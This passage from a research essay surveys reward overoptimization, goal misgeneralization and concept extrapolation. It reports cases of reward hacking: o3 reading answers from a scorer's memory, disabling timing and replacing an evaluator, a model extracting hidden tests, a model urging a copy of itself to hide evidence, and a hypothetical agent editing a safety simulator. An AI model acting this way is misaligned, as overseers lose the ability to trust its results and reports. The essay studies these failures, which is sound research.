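Developers may know that there is a peak, but they can't tell where to stop because they have no gold score to watch. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, link the stopping point to the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

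The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Applying K nats of optimization is like choosing among e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

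The budget K should therefore grow in line with log(pM), where pM is the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to pM. The achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles log(pM) from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The theory gives a rate of growth but no exact stopping point, because p is unknown in practice and the bounds are not tight.

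To test how the peak gold score depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiments clearly show strongly diminishing returns to data, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also only selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, without using human preferences or training a chatbot.

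### When a KL limit gives no protection

A KL budget doesn't help if a system can achieve a very high proxy score while staying close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the starting model's chance of producing an answer with a proxy score above t is 1/t³. Now change the model so that 1% of its answers score above 1,000, and leave the rest unchanged. The average proxy score rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average rises by a similar amount with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The true score barely changes in either case, since nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic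 Goodhart, although the changed model is not necessarily worse than the starting model, just no better.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. The two open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and their search for adversarial inputs found only small increases in reward on extremely improbable text. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, so the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad.

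Both results show that KL is a poor warning sign of a concept breaking down, because it measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's, regardless of what changed. KL can be large for a chatbot that still understands its task but begins every answer with an unusual greeting, and tiny for one that exploits its proxy in one answer out of a hundred. Armstrong's proposal to become cautious when the candidate goals diverge at least relies on the right signal, but none of these experiments measures that divergence.

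### Catastrophe as the limit of optimization

Overoptimized chatbots mostly produce poor answers, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a much more capable agent would do serious damage. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator to keep the tests passing, neither of which an incompetent agent could do.

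They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is at most what an agent would achieve knowing nothing about the environment or the goal. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true goal that the objective must contain to avoid this:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for an outcome could bring it about. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The designers need to describe roughly 1/a safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable.

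This bound depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the total is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The total in the coding example is impossibly large because Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

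The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This rules out concept extrapolation. An extended version lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would be just as high, because similar outcomes are likely attainable in the same circumstances. Armstrong hopes for a system that can extend a concept from one group to another, and the theorem describes the danger if nobody manages to build one.

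Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designers provide, some proxy optimized to some limited level does better than the uninformed agent. KL penalties and early stopping limit optimization in practice, but they also limit how useful the system can be. Updating the objective as the agent acts might avoid this trade-off, but the theorems don't cover that case.

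### When the gold standard is also a proxy

In the experiments with gold models, the "true" score is itself the output of a reward model. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer higher, at 0.55.

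A constant bias in the gold model would shift the whole curve up or down, but it would not produce a false peak. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, noting that a fixed bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. But an error that grows as the answers become stranger could distort the curve and might hide a decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

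*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of gap on more realistic tasks. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. During training, an AI grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics, but only to evaluate the results.

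With a weak grader, the training score climbed while the score from a three-member panel levelled off. At each stage of training, the grader marked some new criteria as satisfied. In medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often a criterion had two requirements and the grader marked it satisfied when the response met only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, HealthBench scores were still improving at the end of training, and the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

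The stronger grader didn't fix the rubrics, though. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges working without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so factual accuracy and brevity suffered, much as a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a loss of beauty in Neth's example.

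## Whether systems recover the intended goal: small tests and frontier models

Experiments with gold models show how soon optimizing a proxy starts to do harm, but not whether a system could have worked out the intended goal from its training data. Researchers began to test whether systems could do so around 2021, using video games and image classifiers with training data that fit an unintended goal as well as the intended one.

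### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

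The reward was correct, since the agents earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as both goals in the earlier example fit the videos of happy humans. Which goal the agents learned therefore depended on their built-in biases, which the researchers expect to favour goals that are easier to learn. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training made colour more important than shape.

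A third game suggests that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward distinguishes it from the intended one. The agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though half the keys were useless.

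Agents did much better with more varied training, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But designers can vary training this way only if they know which features will stop occurring together and can provide correct rewards for those cases. Armstrong wants a system that works without such rewards.

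CoinRun also tests only part of his account of Goodhart's law. The researchers moved the coin themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that strong optimization would have led the agent to situations where the two goals differ.

### Generating a second candidate

DivDis, the method introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), follows the two stages of concept extrapolation, first generating candidates and then choosing among them. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses unlabelled photographs from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

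DivDis trains one neural network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. Training minimizes

labelling error + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designers choose. The first term makes every head label the training photographs correctly. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled photographs reveal about another's, so minimizing it encourages the heads to use different features. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every new photograph while using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving all the new photographs the same label. A person then labels some of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the most accurate head. The researchers usually used 16 labels,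 but in one experiment a single label was enough.

One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled set, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The researchers scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from generating better candidates, the stage Armstrong mostly concentrates on.

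DivDis did less well on a benchmark of celebrity photographs in which the unwanted feature did not always match the label. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81.1% when researchers could use group labels to tune it.

Armstrong's start-up, Aligned AI, released a harder version of the task, called HappyFaces, and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled images, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". The unlabelled images include mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it. The system has to produce one classifier for the text and another for the expression. Armstrong described this to AXRP as a toy model of wireheading, since an AI that could edit the text could write "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face.

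A score of 75% on this benchmark doesn't show that a system has learned to classify both text and expressions. If both classifiers rely on the text, for example, they get 100% on text and 50% on expressions, which averages 75%. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled images were mismatched.

DivDis works best when about half the images are mismatched, because it penalizes mutual information between its classifiers. Suppose half the images contain the text "HAPPY" and half the faces smile. If half the images are mismatched, text and expression are independent, so the correct pair of classifiers has zero mutual information. If only 10% are mismatched, the correct classifiers agree on 90% of the images and have a mutual information of about 0.37 nats, compared with 0.69 for two identical classifiers. The penalty then pushes the classifiers away from the correct answer.

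As in Armstrong's example of the stacked digits, the system needs the unlabelled images to show which features can vary independently, so it must already have data from the new environment. An AI that creates the new environment, for instance by manufacturing videos, might not get such data until it has started to do damage. Aligned AI eventually aims to develop a method that needs only a single ambiguous image, or even one that the system merely predicts.

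Unlike real goals, the benchmark comes with a known number of relevant features, and contestants can also tell what those features are. One commenter compared the task to sorting unlabelled images into four clusters, and suggested that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Another asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images into a face and a caption. The reply was that this would be cheating, because contestants would be using their own knowledge of what the features are.

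### Aligned AI's CoinRun agent

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to an agent in *CoinRun*. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also learned from such levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. It compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

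The researchers tried both ways of using the candidate reward functions. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. The other agent received one bit of information from a person, who looked at an image typical of each candidate and chose the coin. That agent then trained on the chosen reward function for 100,000 steps. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a baseline that moved right, jumping at random.

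| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline score is high because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding obstacles, since it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. In the same situation, ACE went back for the coin. This is good evidence that ACE partly recovered the intended goal, and the prudent agent did so without any human choice.

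ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would have done, so it is unclear how many misses came from a poor reward function and how many from a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper explains little about how it generates candidates. The test was also easy for conservative mixing, because an agent can often get the coin and then continue to the right, which would be impossible if the goals were strictly opposed.

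For Goodhart's law, the most important gap is that the agent barely optimized the reward function it had recovered. ACE trained its agent on the chosen candidate for 100,000 steps, while the standard agent trained for 200 million. The candidate is a learned proxy, like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, and longer training might have exposed its errors.

Armstrong's more recent work on the subject is mostly a plan. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) uses the name "value generalisation" and lists solutions to its three components as outputs that a small research team would produce. The 2023 experiment therefore remains the main evidence that his approach works in an agent.

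### Reward hacking in frontier models

Unlike the agents in these games, large language models have a great deal of general knowledge about what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether this knowledge prevents reward hacking. METR evaluates how well AI models can work on their own, using tasks in software development and AI research.

In one task, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled the step needed for accurate timing. In another case, o3 replaced the evaluator with code that always reported success.

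METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

These rates depend on how METR looked for hacks. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run of the tasks where they had found hacking. HCAST caps its scores, so METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs and people check them. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, it found five hacks in total. The high-score check caught three of them and the AI monitor caught four. METR therefore warns that its figures may be significant underestimates.

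METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several added instructions, and telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of the 20 runs. METR notes that this scenario was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if the stakes seemed real. Human testers earned money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

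Later models respond more to instructions. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. This makes hacks easier to identify, because a model that appears to succeed must have done something unintended.

| Model | Impossible task | Hacking rate | Rate with a prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
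| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The prompt nearly halved the newer model's hacking rate on coding tasks, but the older model hacked more often with the prompt on computer-use tasks. These rates don't measure how often the models hack in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

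Progress hasn't been steady across developers. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably measure its ability. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This is a Goodhart failure in METR's measurement, because the score no longer reflected how well the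 model could do the work.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents within the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected hacks could therefore mean either that a model hacks less or that it hides its hacks better. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

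### Having the concept and acting on it

METR's 2025 results are a problem for Armstrong's diagnosis. ACE needed a special algorithm to produce "get the coin" as a candidate, but o3 could already recognize that its plan went against the user's intention. At least in this sense, o3 had the right candidate and did something else, so a better way of generating candidates would not have prevented the hack.

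What training rewarded may explain this. METR's tests give a model no reward, so hacking there is probably a habit from similar tasks in training. In CoinRun, the training data fit the coin and the right-hand end equally well as goals. When a coding task has a flaw in its tests, the data favour the wrong goal, because a model that exploits the flaw can score higher than one that does the work. Armstrong accepts that the video-making goal will always fit the training data best, so his remedy needs a second step in which the designers' choice overrides the data. ACE included such a step, in which the candidate that the person chose became the agent's new reward. A language model's ability to describe what users want doesn't by itself change what its training rewards.

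Developers could train on that ability by having one model judge whether another's work is what the user intended and penalizing anything the judge considers cheating. METR warns that this also rewards hacks the judge fails to notice, and points to OpenAI's finding that such training sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. The judge is another proxy, and its concept of cheating has to apply correctly to the strange solutions that a strong optimizer finds, which is again the problem of concept extrapolation. METR thinks it may be more robust to use the judge to find flaws in the scoring code and then fix them.

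Armstrong's account also has a good defense against the o3 results. Copying the answer from the grader is a familiar kind of cheating, so recognizing it doesn't show that a model could extend "what the user intended" to unfamiliar cases. METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers don't show that o3 considered the user's intention when it chose that plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its hacks did follow the user's intention.

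People also find some of these cases hard. In one coding task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but wasn't sure that trying to read answers that don't exist is really cheating. It would be much harder to check a model's judgment about whether a being with no continuity of experience can be happy, because people haven't settled the answer. METR's results show that a missing concept doesn't cause all reward hacking, but they provide little evidence about how well models would extend concepts to a very different world.

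Both problems could occur together. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) agree with Armstrong in blaming optimization that goes beyond the evaluator's training data. But they also argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into deception. In Armstrong's terms, such a model has separated the two candidates. If it is trying to score highly, separating them makes it better at finding cases where the evaluator and the task differ.

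The two problems are harder to tell apart when nobody can easily check the work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers why models might do well mainly on work that people can check. A model may be "fitness-seeking", meaning that it is motivated to perform well in training and evaluations, so it makes an effort only where somebody might check. Or it may have had too little feedback on hard-to-check work to learn how to do it well, even if it tries. A model could also make too little effort without being fitness-seeking.

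Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking models to adapt quickly when developers tell them what will earn a reward, if they trust the information. Developers could therefore give a model a hard-to-check problem with and without telling it that experts will later examine its work, then have experts who don't know which instructions it received compare the results. A large and immediate improvement would suggest that the model already knew how to do the work. If there were no improvement, the model might lack the relevant concepts or skills, or it might not believe the developers.
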